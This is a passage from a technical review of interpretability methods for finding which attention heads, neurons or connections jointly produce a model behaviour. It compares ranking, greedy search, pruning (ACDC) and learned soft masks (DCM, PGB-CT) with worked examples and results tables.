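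The other cause is cancellation between routes. Suppose a component adds 2.00 to the output directly and removes 1.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, that part becomes −1.995 and the estimated total falls to 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer on the indirect route disrupts the cancellation. This takes one extra backward pass per layer, and it helps less over a dataset, because effects that cancel on one pair of prompts often don't cancel on another. For neurons on a dataset, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching.

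Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which depends on the whole network downstream of the component. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that correcting only the nearest non-linear step, as AtP\* does for attention, is not enough. However, AtP\* itself was not tested, because it scores queries and keys separately.

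They divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, and flag components that score above about 0.3. The hypothetical saturated component scores about 4, so they would flag it. Adding the term to its estimate would give −0.39, still far from −3.51, because the curve is so flat at a = 6 that neither its first nor its second derivative reflects the drop. For such cases, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one.

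The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

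On factual recall, the correction leaves an error of nearly half the range. Even where it works, it doesn't seem to save compute, because each component needs its own second-derivative calculation. That takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. For a short list of doubtful components, exact patches seem to take less compute and give more accurate results.

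Other recent work changes the gradient rule. Zhang and Wang say that two methods from 2025, RelP and EAP-GP, find more faithful circuits. They also describe Guided-AP, a 2026 method that makes a few exact patches, learns the gradient's systematic errors from them, and corrects the remaining scores.

An error in the gradient estimate can leave an important head off a shortlist. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small helps detect the repeated name in the indirect-object circuit. It ranked 7th among all heads by exact patching, but the gradient estimate of its effect was 4.4 times too small, which placed it 27th. Shortlisting twenty heads by gradient would have missed it, but shortlisting thirty, patching each exactly and then taking the top twenty would have kept it.

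### Scoring components from random subsets

An exact patch still measures a component only while the rest of the model is intact. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, score components under joint ablation instead. Their method, COAR, ablates a random subset C′ of components, records the output on one example, and repeats this many thousands of times. A linear regression then gives each component a fixed weight:

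$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates component i's average contribution across many states in which other components are missing. Shah and colleagues tested both these weights and scores from single ablations by using them to predict the output for subsets that the regression had not used. The last two columns give the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs on three image classifiers.

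| Classifier | Components | Share ablated | Ablated runs per image | COAR | Single ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Shah and colleagues remark that nothing about such non-linear models led them to expect a sum to work this well. An additive model can predict joint effects fairly well even when effects measured in the intact model do not, as the low figures for single ablation show, so a ranking can fail because of how its scores were measured rather than because they were added. The better scores take 2.4 to 22 times as many runs as ablating each component once, and correlations of 0.65 to 0.76 still leave 42% to 58% of the variance unexplained. Shah and colleagues report that the method is also predictive for two language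 models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

They also used the weights to pick the components whose removal should change the outputs on target images most, compared with the outputs on reference images, and ablated those components together. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 components cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. They then trained a classifier to answer "airplane" when an image contained a planted blue square. Ablating 25 components raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Additive scores can therefore identify small sets of components with large, specific joint effects, although these tests do not show whether other sets of the same size would do better.

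### Whether single scores predict a joint effect

Yan and colleagues dispute the additive assumption directly. They patched pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small and found joint effects both above and below the sum of the single effects. They conclude that linear approximations do not hold in general. The Taylor expansion shows where a difference can arise. For two components i and j that run in parallel, to second order,

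$$\text{joint effect} \approx \text{effect}_i + \text{effect}_j + \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

An exact patch of one component includes its curvature but not the last term, which depends on both components. The number of calculations needed to measure that term for every pair grows with N².

Adding up the effects of single components can also fail when all the effects are linear. If component A acts only through component B, the sum counts the same signal twice, and both components take up places in the ranking because of it.

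A defender of ranking can argue that the order of the scores matters more than their sum, and that additivity is often close enough for the order to be useful. COAR's fit supports the second point, at least for random subsets. The joint test then checks the selected set, which requires one more run per prompt. If ten heads have single effects that add up to 3.0 but a joint effect of 1.2, the researcher knows that they overlap or cancel and can look for a better set.

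### Components that never reach the shortlist

The joint test measures only the components in the selected set. Suppose C and D each lower the logit difference by 1 when patched and do not interact. A and B back each other up, so patching either one alone has no effect, but patching both lowers the logit difference by 3. With a size limit of 2, ranking selects C and D. This set passes the test because its joint effect of 2 equals the sum of the single effects. The correct set is A and B, which has the larger joint effect.

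A failed test does little to show what a circuit is missing. When Hanna and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small could match verbs to subjects, plain EAP scored the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming connections, and removing such dead ends left circuits of 100 and 200 connections empty. The failure was obvious, but the researchers had to compare the circuits with those from other methods to find its cause.

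Kramár and colleagues offer a check for missed components. They set aside the top of the ranking, 1,024 components in their demonstration, and patch random subsets of the remainder, including each component with probability p. For every component n they then compute

$$\hat I(n) = \text{mean effect of subsets with } n \;-\; \text{mean effect of subsets without } n$$

A statistical test uses these differences to set an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest single effect the ranking missed. Each joint patch gives information about every component, so the check takes far less compute than patching them all one by one. In one demonstration, the bound converged fairly early to the largest effect the ranking had actually missed.

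The check assumes that effects roughly add, and it bounds single effects. A and B have a joint effect of 3 but single effects of zero, so leaving them out does not count as an error by this definition. A subset that contains A also contains B with probability p, so A's estimated effect is 3p, or 0.3 if p is 0.1. Kramár and colleagues treat such a deviation as a small bias in the estimate. A researcher who looks only for missed effects above 0.5 would then clear the remaining components, even though they include A and B.

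Backups of shortlisted components are even harder to find. Suppose a backup head is idle on both the clean and the corrupted prompt and becomes active only when the main head is ablated. Its activation doesn't change between the two prompts, so EAP, EAP-IG and AtP\* all give it a score of zero. Subset sampling also misses it, because the main head is among the components set aside and stays intact in every sample. Finding such a head requires ablating the main one first, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

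## The case for building the set through joint tests

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating the name movers and then testing the other heads again. A search can likewise retest the remaining components at every step, judging each by what it adds to those already chosen. This takes more runs than ranking components by their individual effects, but it measures candidates under conditions closer to those of the final set.

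This example uses five hypothetical components and a size limit of 2. The effect is how much the logit difference falls when an experimenter patches the listed components.

| Patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 3 |
| C alone | 2 |
| D alone, or E alone | 0 |
| A and B | 3 |
| A and C | 5 |
| D and E | 6 |

The effects of A and B overlap, as they would if A acted only through B, while D and E serve as backups for each other. In every other pair, the two effects add.

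A ranking selects A and B, whose joint effect is only 3. A greedy search also starts with A, which ties with B, but then tests the other four with A patched. B now adds nothing and C adds 2, so the search selects C and reaches 5. It misses D and E, which have a joint effect of 6 but add nothing one at a time. Only a search over all ten pairs finds them. Greedy selection therefore avoids the redundant pair that the ranking selects, but it can still miss a pair whose members have no effect separately.

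### Forward greedy selection

If H is the set chosen so far and L is the joint effect, each round of forward greedy selection adds the component

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \notin H} L(H \cup \{i\})$$

and the search stops when H has S members. The first round tests N candidates, the second N − 1, and so on, for a total of

$$NS - \frac{S(S-1)}{2}$$

joint tests, each of them on every prompt. Choosing 154 of 384 heads takes 47,355 tests, against 384 for a ranking. That is a share of 40%, the largest that Yan and colleagues use in their main experiments. Ten of the same heads would take 3,795. For the 9,216 MLP output coordinates of GPT-2 small, a 40% share would take about 27 million, which is why greedy searches usually work on heads.

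One long greedy search also gives a set for every smaller size limit, because the first ten components it selects are the greedy set for S = 10. The best set of one size doesn't have to contain the best set of a smaller size. In the example, the best single component is A or B, and neither belongs to the best pair.

Researchers usually shorten the search by screening the candidates first. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They ablated each head on its own and kept the 30 whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right answer. A greedy search then ablated a growing group of these heads, stopping after ten heads or when the next head added less than 5% of the first head's damage. This takes at most 255 joint tests. Of the five models they studied,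 the one with the most heads has 1,152, and an unscreened search for ten heads in that model would take 11,475 tests.

Kadir and colleagues used the greedy search to cross-check a separate selection method. They point out that the search can credit a head that single tests miss because another head is redundant with it. But they searched only the top 30 heads by single ablation. A head that is only partly backed up may rank that high, but D and E would not.

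The stopping rule creates a similar problem. Suppose the five-component search has already chosen A and C. B, D and E each add nothing on their own, so a search without a stopping rule has to pick one arbitrarily. If it picks D, it will find in the next round that E adds 6. A search that stops when the gains become small ends before that round and misses the effect.

### Pruning instead of adding

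A search can also start with every component patched and restore them one at a time, always choosing the one whose restoration reduces the effect least. If the groups in the example don't interact, patching all five components has an effect of 11. Restoring A doesn't reduce the effect, because B still carries the same effect. Restoring C then lowers it by 2, and restoring B lowers it by 3. This leaves D and E, the best pair.

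Starting from the full set helps here because each backup is tested while the other is already patched. The same procedure can fail where components overlap. Suppose P has an effect of 4, Q and R have effects of 3 each, and P duplicates part of Q and part of R. Patching all three has an effect of 6, and so does patching only Q and R. Restoring P therefore leaves the effect unchanged, and the search discards P first even though it is the strongest single component. With a size limit of 1, the search ends with an effect of 3, while forward selection picks P and gets 4. Backward search also takes many tests when the final set is small. Reducing 384 heads to ten, for example, takes 73,865 tests.

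ACDC, the procedure that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prunes connections from an intact model. It works backwards from the output:

1. Take a component near the output and corrupt one of its incoming connections, using the value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output.
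3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move to earlier components that still have a route to the output.

These are joint tests because every connection removed so far stays corrupted during the next test. The procedure tests each connection at most once, so it takes far fewer runs than a greedy search that retests all remaining candidates in every round. The threshold, rather than a size limit, determines how much of the model is kept.

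Suppose we apply pruning to the backup example, treating each of the five components as one connection, measuring damage by the logit difference, and setting the threshold at 1. Corrupting A lowers the logit difference by 3, so A stays in the circuit, and B and C stay for the same reason. Corrupting D has no effect, so D is removed. With D gone, corrupting E lowers the logit difference by 6, so E stays. The circuit therefore includes E, which scored zero under both ranking and greedy selection. If the procedure had tested E before D, it would have kept D and removed E.

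Leaving out one backup is not necessarily a mistake, because ACDC looks for components that preserve a behaviour while everything else is corrupted, and either D or E is enough for that. But a researcher who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know about both, and a circuit that contains only E doesn't show that D exists.

ACDC uses joint tests, but edge attribution patching, which ranks edges, outperformed it on average in the comparison by Syed and colleagues. Anyone who argues for joint tests has to explain this result, perhaps by ACDC's dependence on order and threshold, and cannot assume that testing components together always improves the answer.

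### Scoring removal and recovery together

A joint search can select components for more than one property at once. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for sets of heads that remove an effect when ablated and also reproduce it when patched. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, a sequence of 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As. The prompt then asked the model to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The count effect, Δ, is the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

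They scored each set of heads in two ways:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after zeroing the heads' outputs at the last position. Γ is the shift produced by giving the heads their average outputs from prompts with the other count. Recovery is the mean over both directions, from few Bs to many and from many to few. A perfect set scores 1 on both measures. Overshooting lowers recovery, so a patch that shifts the logit difference by 1.5Δ scores 0.5.

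The search, balanced utility causal selection (BUC), has three stages. It first ranks all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes with the count, and keeps the top 192. It then tests each of these alone, scores it by the average of removal and recovery, and keeps the top 48. Finally, a forward greedy search adds up to 12 heads, stopping when removal reaches 0.85 and recovery reaches 0.70. After the first ranking, this requires at most 702 evaluations of a head or set, compared with 4,542 for a greedy search over all the heads.

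Li and colleagues compared the result with the same number of heads from the top of the initial ranking. They repeated the experiment for four arrangements of the letters.

| Arrangement | Heads | Removal, BUC | Removal, ranking | Recovery, BUC | Recovery, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.704 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
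| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.895 | 0.823 | 0.716 |

BUC recovered more of the effect in every arrangement but removed less of it. Both methods met the two thresholds in the same three arrangements and missed them when the Cs came first. The gain in recovery was usually larger than the loss in removal, so BUC had a higher average score in three arrangements and tied in the first.

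This comparison does not show that joint testing caused the improvement, because Li and colleagues changed the objective along with the search, as they acknowledge. The ranking used direct contributions to the logits, while BUC optimised removal and recovery. A fair test, which they did not run, would rank the same 48 heads by their single scores on BUC's objective, take the top few and evaluate them together. In the first row of the table, BUC gained recovery and lost removal relative to the ranking, as it did with larger sets. Joint testing cannot explain that difference, because the row covers only one head.

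A further experiment offers weak evidence for the search itself. When Li and colleagues gave removal three times the weight of recovery, the greedy sets averaged 5.5 heads over the four arrangements, scoring 0.865 on removal and 0.812 on recovery. The ranked sets average 5.75 heads, scoring 0.863 and 0.789. Greedy selection was slightly better on both measures with slightly fewer heads, but its lead of 0.002 on removal is too small to mean much.

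They also compared greedy selection with the best possible set in small pools. For each arrangement, they took two pools of eight heads from the 48 candidates and scored all 256 subsets of each. The greedy set never scored more than 0.043 below the best set of the same maximum size, so greedy selection lost little once the pool was fixed. But all the heads had passed the single-head screen, so the check could not measure the effect of discarding the others.

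### Restoring the inputs of a kept set

Dependence between components is a particular problem when a researcher wants to keep a small set and remove everything else. A late head or neuron may write the answer directly to the output, but it can't if the search has removed the components that feed it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, designed a search that puts those components back.

Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components. These are the neurons of the MLP blocks and the separate channels of the attention heads, 64 to a head. The search handles one prediction at a time, and removes components only at the position where the model makes that prediction. It has three steps:

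1. **Seed.** Rank the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit. Remove the top one, then the top two, and so on until the prediction changes. The components removed by then, 13 at the median, form the first set.
2. **Repair.** Keep this set and zero every other component at the position. If the model no longer predicts the token, find the member whose contribution has dropped furthest below its normal value, and add the components that supply its input until it recovers. Repeat until the token returns.
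3. **Cut.** Test the removal of each member and drop those that the set can spare, several at a time where possible. Stop when the removal of any one member would change the prediction.

The repair step uses information that a ranking lacks. It identifies which member of the set has lost its input and looks for the source of that input, rather than taking the next component on the list.

The final sets had a median size of eight components. Across 115 predictions, keeping the eight components with the largest direct contributions reproduced the token only 7% of the time, and keeping eight random components never did. The components that write most strongly to the output are therefore rarely enough without the ones that feed into them. The search's success on all 115 predictions is less informative, because it was guaranteed by checking for the known token on the same prompt at every step.

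The initial ranking appears to matter less than the later steps. When Oskin reran the search from an equally large random set of components, it found a sufficient set for 85% of predictions, compared with 89% from the ranked seed. The sets had the same median size, but the search took about 50% more work.

Repair does not always work. When it failed, it had added an average of 489 components, and as many as 962, but the model still did not produce the token. Searches also take more computation in larger models. A search takes a few dozen forward passes in a 12-layer model, but for a minority of predictions in a 24-layer model, it reached a limit ten times higher without finishing. Oskin treats every set size as an upper bound because a smaller sufficient set may exist.

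### Testing every combination in a small pool

When the size limit is low and the pool is small, a researcher can test every combination instead of choosing components greedily. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for up to three heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They zeroed each head alone, measured accuracy on a discovery set, and kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best results. They then tested all 45 pairs and 120 triples of those ten, and chose the best single head, pair or triple. For a model with 576 heads, this takes 741 tests, while testing every triple would take about 31.7 million.

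The chosen sets improved accuracy on separate test questions for all three models and all four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. On short programming problems, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 47.8% to 53.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared each ablated model with the intact one. This shows that helpful sets exist, but not how much the joint stage contributed beyond the single-head screen. Comparing the chosen set with the three heads that scored best individually would measure that contribution.

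The search always finds the set with the best discovery score within the pool, so any better set must include a head that the screen rejected. Nguyen and colleagues concede that screening heads individually can exclude combinations that help only when the heads are ablated together, and that a helpful set could exist even if the search fails to find one. In the five-component example, a pool of the top three would contain A, B and C. The exhaustive stage would find A and C, with an effect of 5, but could not find D and E.

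The screen could score components from random subsets, as Shah and colleagues did, instead of relying on tests in an intact model. Suppose an experimenter patches each of the five components with probability one half. Patching D adds 6 whenever E is also patched, for an average of 3. Patching A adds 3 only when B is not patched, for an average of 1.5, and C always adds 2, so D and E now rank first. If the probability is 10% instead, D's average falls to 0.6 and A's rises to 2.7, which puts D and E last again. Ablating more than the 5% to 10% of components that Shah and colleagues used would reveal more backup, but it would also push the model further from its normal operation.

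### What a search can guarantee

Greedy selection has a well-known guarantee if L satisfies two conditions. Adding a component must never reduce the joint effect, and the gains from adding components separately must not fall too far short of the gain from adding them together. A number γ measures the second condition. It is the smallest value, over the sets that the proof considers, of

$$\frac{\text{sum of the separate gains}}{\text{gain from adding all of them at once}}$$

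capped at 1. If γ is positive, the greedy set satisfies

$$L(\text{greedy}) \ge (1 - e^{-\gamma})\, L(\text{best})$$

With γ = 1, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best joint effect. Adding D or E alone gains nothing, but adding both gains 6, so γ is 0 and the guarantee disappears. Greedy selection still achieves an effect of 5 out of a possible 6 in the example, but only because of the numbers chosen. If D and E together had an effect of 600, it would still select A and C.

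Li and colleagues prove this bound for their problem but show that its conditions fail for the score they optimised. In their pools of eight heads, adding a head lowered the score in 17% to 31% of cases, and the smallest ratios were between −5.8 and −2.6. The proof concerns a simpler score without the penalty for overshooting. It also compares the greedy set only with other sets from the screened pool, so it would not apply to sets containing discarded heads even if the conditions held.

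A better algorithm is unlikely to solve the set problem in general, because the problem is at least as hard as finding a clique, which is a group of points in a graph that are all joined to each other by lines. Any graph can be turned into a network with one component per point and one neuron per line. Each neuron lowers the logit difference by 1 only when both components at the ends of its line are patched. Patching a single component then has no effect, and patching a set has an effect equal to the number of lines between its members. A set of S components therefore has an effect of S(S − 1)/2 only if its members form a clique. Finding a clique of a given size is NP-hard, and no known algorithm does this in time polynomial in the sizes of both the graph and the clique.

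In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham reach similar conclusions about circuits. They prove that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even in multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, and that many remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough. These results concern the worst case, and trained models may be easier to search if their layers are as loosely coupled as McGrath and colleagues found.

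A researcher can also accept a set that isn't the smallest possible. A set is sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when everything else is ablated. If the full model is sufficient and the empty set is not, the difficulty of finding a minimal sufficient set depends heavily on what "minimal" means.

| Property of the sufficient set | Tests needed for N components |
|---|---|
| At least one member is indispensable | About log₂ N |
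| No single member can be dropped | Up to about N²/2, or N if sufficiency is monotone |
| No group of members can be dropped | N if sufficiency is monotone; otherwise possibly every subset |
| No sufficient set is smaller | No efficient general method known, even if sufficiency is monotone |

The first property is easy to achieve. With the components listed in any order, a binary search can find a k for which the first k − 1 components fail and the first k succeed. The k-th component is then indispensable to the set of the first k. This takes 16 tests for Oskin's 46,080 components, but the resulting set may contain thousands of useless members.

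Sufficiency is monotone if adding components to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. One pass through the components then gives a set from which none can be removed, because a component whose removal breaks a large set also breaks any smaller part of that set when removed from it. Without monotonicity, a component that was necessary early in the search may become dispensable later. Two components may also be removable only together, as when one pushes towards the right answer and the other cancels it. Oskin's search stops when no single component can be removed, so its final set may still contain such pairs.

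Even a set from which nothing can be dropped may be much larger than the smallest set that preserves the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour survives if the model keeps either component X or all of Y₁ to Y₁₀. A search that removes X first will end with all ten Y components and be unable to drop any of them, although X alone would have been enough.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes monotonicity the basis of a method for finding circuits with provable guarantees. The method combines circuit search with neural network verification, which computes bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a continuous range. Its guarantees cover continuous ranges of both inputs and replacement values, whereas an ordinary patching test checks only the ones the experimenter tried. The method also guarantees several forms of minimality. In the paper's experiments, these guarantees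 were substantially stronger than those of sampling-based methods. The minimality results depend on monotonicity, however, and components that oppose one another, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, are an obvious way for a language model to violate it.

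## The case for learning the whole set at once

Greedy search and exact ranking either patch a component completely or leave it alone. A third approach patches every component partway and uses gradient descent to choose which ones to patch fully. It relies on a soft mask, which gives each component a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. A head with a weight of 0.3 outputs 70% of the value it computes in the current run plus 30% of its value on the other prompt. The joint effect L(m) then varies smoothly with all N weights, and one backward pass gives its slope with respect to each of them. Gradient descent changes every weight a little, recomputes the slopes and repeats. At the end, the components whose weights exceed a threshold form the set.

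Attribution patching also uses slopes, but it takes them in the intact model, where a backup component has no effect. A soft mask takes them while the other components are partly patched. In the five-component example from the last section, A and B overlap with a joint effect of 3, C adds 2, and D and E back each other up with a joint effect of 6. If partial patching interpolates between the full effects, then

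$$L(m) = 3(m_A + m_B - m_A m_B) + 2m_C + 6\,m_D m_E$$

| Component | Slope with nothing patched | Slope with everything half patched |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D, E | 0 | 3 |

Components D and E rank last in the intact model but first in the half-patched one. Raising the weight of D also raises the slope for E, so gradient descent can select the pair, which ranking and greedy selection miss.

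Real networks don't interpolate so neatly. The OR-gate neuron σ(6a + 6b − 3) has a slope of 0.0007 for each input when both are clean and 0.27 when both are half patched, so the soft mask reveals the backup. Tripling all three constants lowers the half-patched slope to 0.002, even though patching both inputs still takes the neuron from about 1 to about 0. Even a soft mask can therefore miss a strongly saturated backup. Half-patched values are also mixtures of two runs, and the model may never produce them on a real prompt.

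### Desiderata-based Component Masking

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) used a soft mask to find the components of LLaMA-13B that look up a variable's value in prompts of the form "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". The candidates were the model's 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLP blocks, which they patched only at the last token.

Their method, Desiderata-based Component Masking (DCM), starts from a list of requirements for the set. Each requirement consists of original prompts, alternate prompts and the answers that the patched model should give. Davies and colleagues set two:

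- **Value dependence.** If the alternate prompt says x = 4, patching should change the answer from 7 to 6.
- **Operation invariance.** If the alternate prompt asks for x − y, patching should leave the answer at 7, because the components that fetch x should not depend on what the model does with it.

Davies and colleagues trained a mask of patching weights by gradient descent, alternating between the two requirements. A penalty on the weights, of strength λ = 0.03, kept the set small, and they then rounded each weight to 0 or 1. They trained the mask on 90 examples of addition and subtraction and tested it on 90 others, scoring only the first digit of the answer. They also tested it on multiplication, which was not in the training data.

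| Mask | Value dependence, + and − | Operation invariance, + and − | Value dependence, × | Operation invariance, + and × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten components, first requirement only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten components, both requirements | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With the first requirement alone, the mask selected ten late MLP blocks. Davies and colleagues suggest that these blocks write the finished answer, which would explain why patching them also changed the answer when only the operation differed. With both requirements, the mask selected nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP block. The second requirement therefore excluded most of the late MLP blocks, which would have scored well on a measure of changed answers alone.

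The held-out results show that the set meets both requirements, even on an operation it was not trained for. They don't show that joint learning was necessary, because Davies and colleagues did not compare DCM with other ways of choosing ten components. A ranking could also score each component on both requirements. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which applies DCM to the way models keep track of entities in a text, defends the method on the grounds that it needs far less computation than patching components one by one and can find components that work together.

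### Penalised gradient-based causal tracing

Davies and colleagues controlled the size of the set only indirectly, by adjusting λ. Yan and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, wanted a method that could meet a given size limit and work with many output measures. Their algorithm, penalised gradient-based causal tracing (PGB-CT), minimises

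$$\frac{1}{1 + L(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

The first term falls as the joint effect rises. It equals 1 when patching has no effect, 0.5 when L is 1 and about 0.01 when L is 100. Yan and colleagues use this transformation because some of their measures have no upper limit, and a raw score in the thousands would far outweigh any penalty. The second term increases with the total amount of patching, which keeps the set small. The third is largest when a weight is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so it pushes weights towards values that rounding will not change.

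Together, the two penalties have a slope with respect to each weight of

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2(1 - 2m_i)$$

Gradient descent moves a weight against this slope. Yan and colleagues use λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001 in one comparison, which makes the slope zero at a weight of 0.55. The penalties then push weights below 0.55 towards 0 and weights above it towards 1.

| Weight | Slope of the penalties | Direction of the push |
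|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | Towards 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | Towards 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | None |
| 1 | −0.0009 | Towards 1 |

All weights start at 0.5, just below the turning point of 0.55. A component's weight rises only if its contribution to the joint effect outweighs a small push towards 0. Once the weight passes 0.55, the penalties help keep it high. Increasing λ₁ relative to λ₂ raises the turning point. If the two are equal, as in another of their experiments, the turning point is 1, and only the first term of the loss can keep a weight high.

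These penalties look tiny, but so are the effects of most heads. For GPT-2 small on WinoGender, a set of sentences about gender and occupations, PGB-CT's best 40% of heads have a joint effect of 0.049, or less than 0.001 per head. Penalties at full strength from the start would remove components before their slopes became informative, so Yan and colleagues raise λ₁ and λ₂ steadily during training. The algorithm runs as follows:

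1. Give every component a weight of 0.5.
2. Take a small batch of prompts, save the components' values on the alternate prompts, and run the original prompts with the mixed values.
3. Compute the loss and its slopes, and adjust all the weights with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. Set any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1.
4. After each pass through the dataset, collect the components with weights above 0.5. Stop if there are S or fewer of them. Otherwise raise the penalties and continue.

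The size limit S appears only in the stopping rule. The number of components can drop from above S to well below it between two checks, so the final set may have fewer than S components. In tests on GPT-2 small, removing the λ₁ term prevented the algorithm from reaching a small set, and removing the λ₂ term lowered the joint effect.

### Results on attention heads

Yan and colleagues tested PGB-CT on five GPT-2 models, including a compressed version called DistilGPT2, and on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For heads, they used 44 prompts from WinoGender and 160 from WinoBias. A typical prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", and the alternate prompt replaces "she" with "he". They took the ratio of the probability of a continuation that goes against the stereotype, such as "had completed the repair", to that of one that fits it, such as "could pay with cash". The measure is the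 proportional change in this ratio when the set is patched, so 0.2 means that the ratio rose by 20%.

Yan and colleagues compared the algorithm with top-k selection, greedy selection and a random baseline, which was the best of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of the permitted size. The table shows the results on WinoGender with 10% of the heads, except that the greedy times are for a search that continued to 40% of the heads. They left greedy selection out for the larger and newer models because it took too long.

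| Model | Heads | Random | Top-k | PGB-CT | Greedy | Minutes, top-k | Minutes, PGB-CT | Minutes, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 23 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.208 | 2.76 | 1.56 | 357 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.152 | – | 9.46 | 2.43 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0.047 | 0.155 | 0.159 | – | 29.38 | 3.45 | – |
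| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.042 | – | 13.01 | 3.21 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.326 | 0.450 | 0.366 | – | 10.31 | 1.90 | – |

PGB-CT performed nearly as well as greedy selection wherever both ran, and on GPT-2 medium it was 229 times faster. At this set size, its advantage over top-k was only 2% to 6% for the first five models. With 40% of the heads, the advantage grew to between 11% and 14%.

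Most of the effect on GPT-2 medium comes from a single head. The best head alone scores 0.189 on WinoGender, and using PGB-CT to choose 38 heads, the 10% limit, adds only 0.014. On WinoBias, the best head alone scores 0.377, slightly more than the 0.374 for the top 38 heads ranked by single effect. PGB-CT scores 0.381 and greedy selection 0.391. The joint methods did find better sets, but a researcher who wanted a sparse explanation of this model would lose little by using only the best head.

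PGB-CT did not always score higher than top-k, although Yan and colleagues write that it did across all models and set sizes. In their table for Llama-3.2-1B on WinoGender, top-k scored 0.450 with 10% of the heads, against 0.366 for PGB-CT. Even with 20% of the heads, PGB-CT scored only 0.444. At larger sizes PGB-CT did better, scoring 0.477 at 30% and 2.449 at 40%, while top-k fell to 0.366. On WinoBias, PGB-CT beat top-k on this model at every size, including by 0.752 to 0.279 at 10%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best set, and the WinoGender result at 10% shows that it can do worse than a simple ranking.

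PGB-CT's speed advantage also depends on whether the comparison includes the time needed to choose λ₁ and λ₂. Yan and colleagues chose them with a grid search between 0 and 0.1, but don't say whether the reported times include that search. Trying five values of each would take 25 runs, or 39 minutes on GPT-2 medium. That is still nine times faster than greedy selection, but 14 times slower than top-k.

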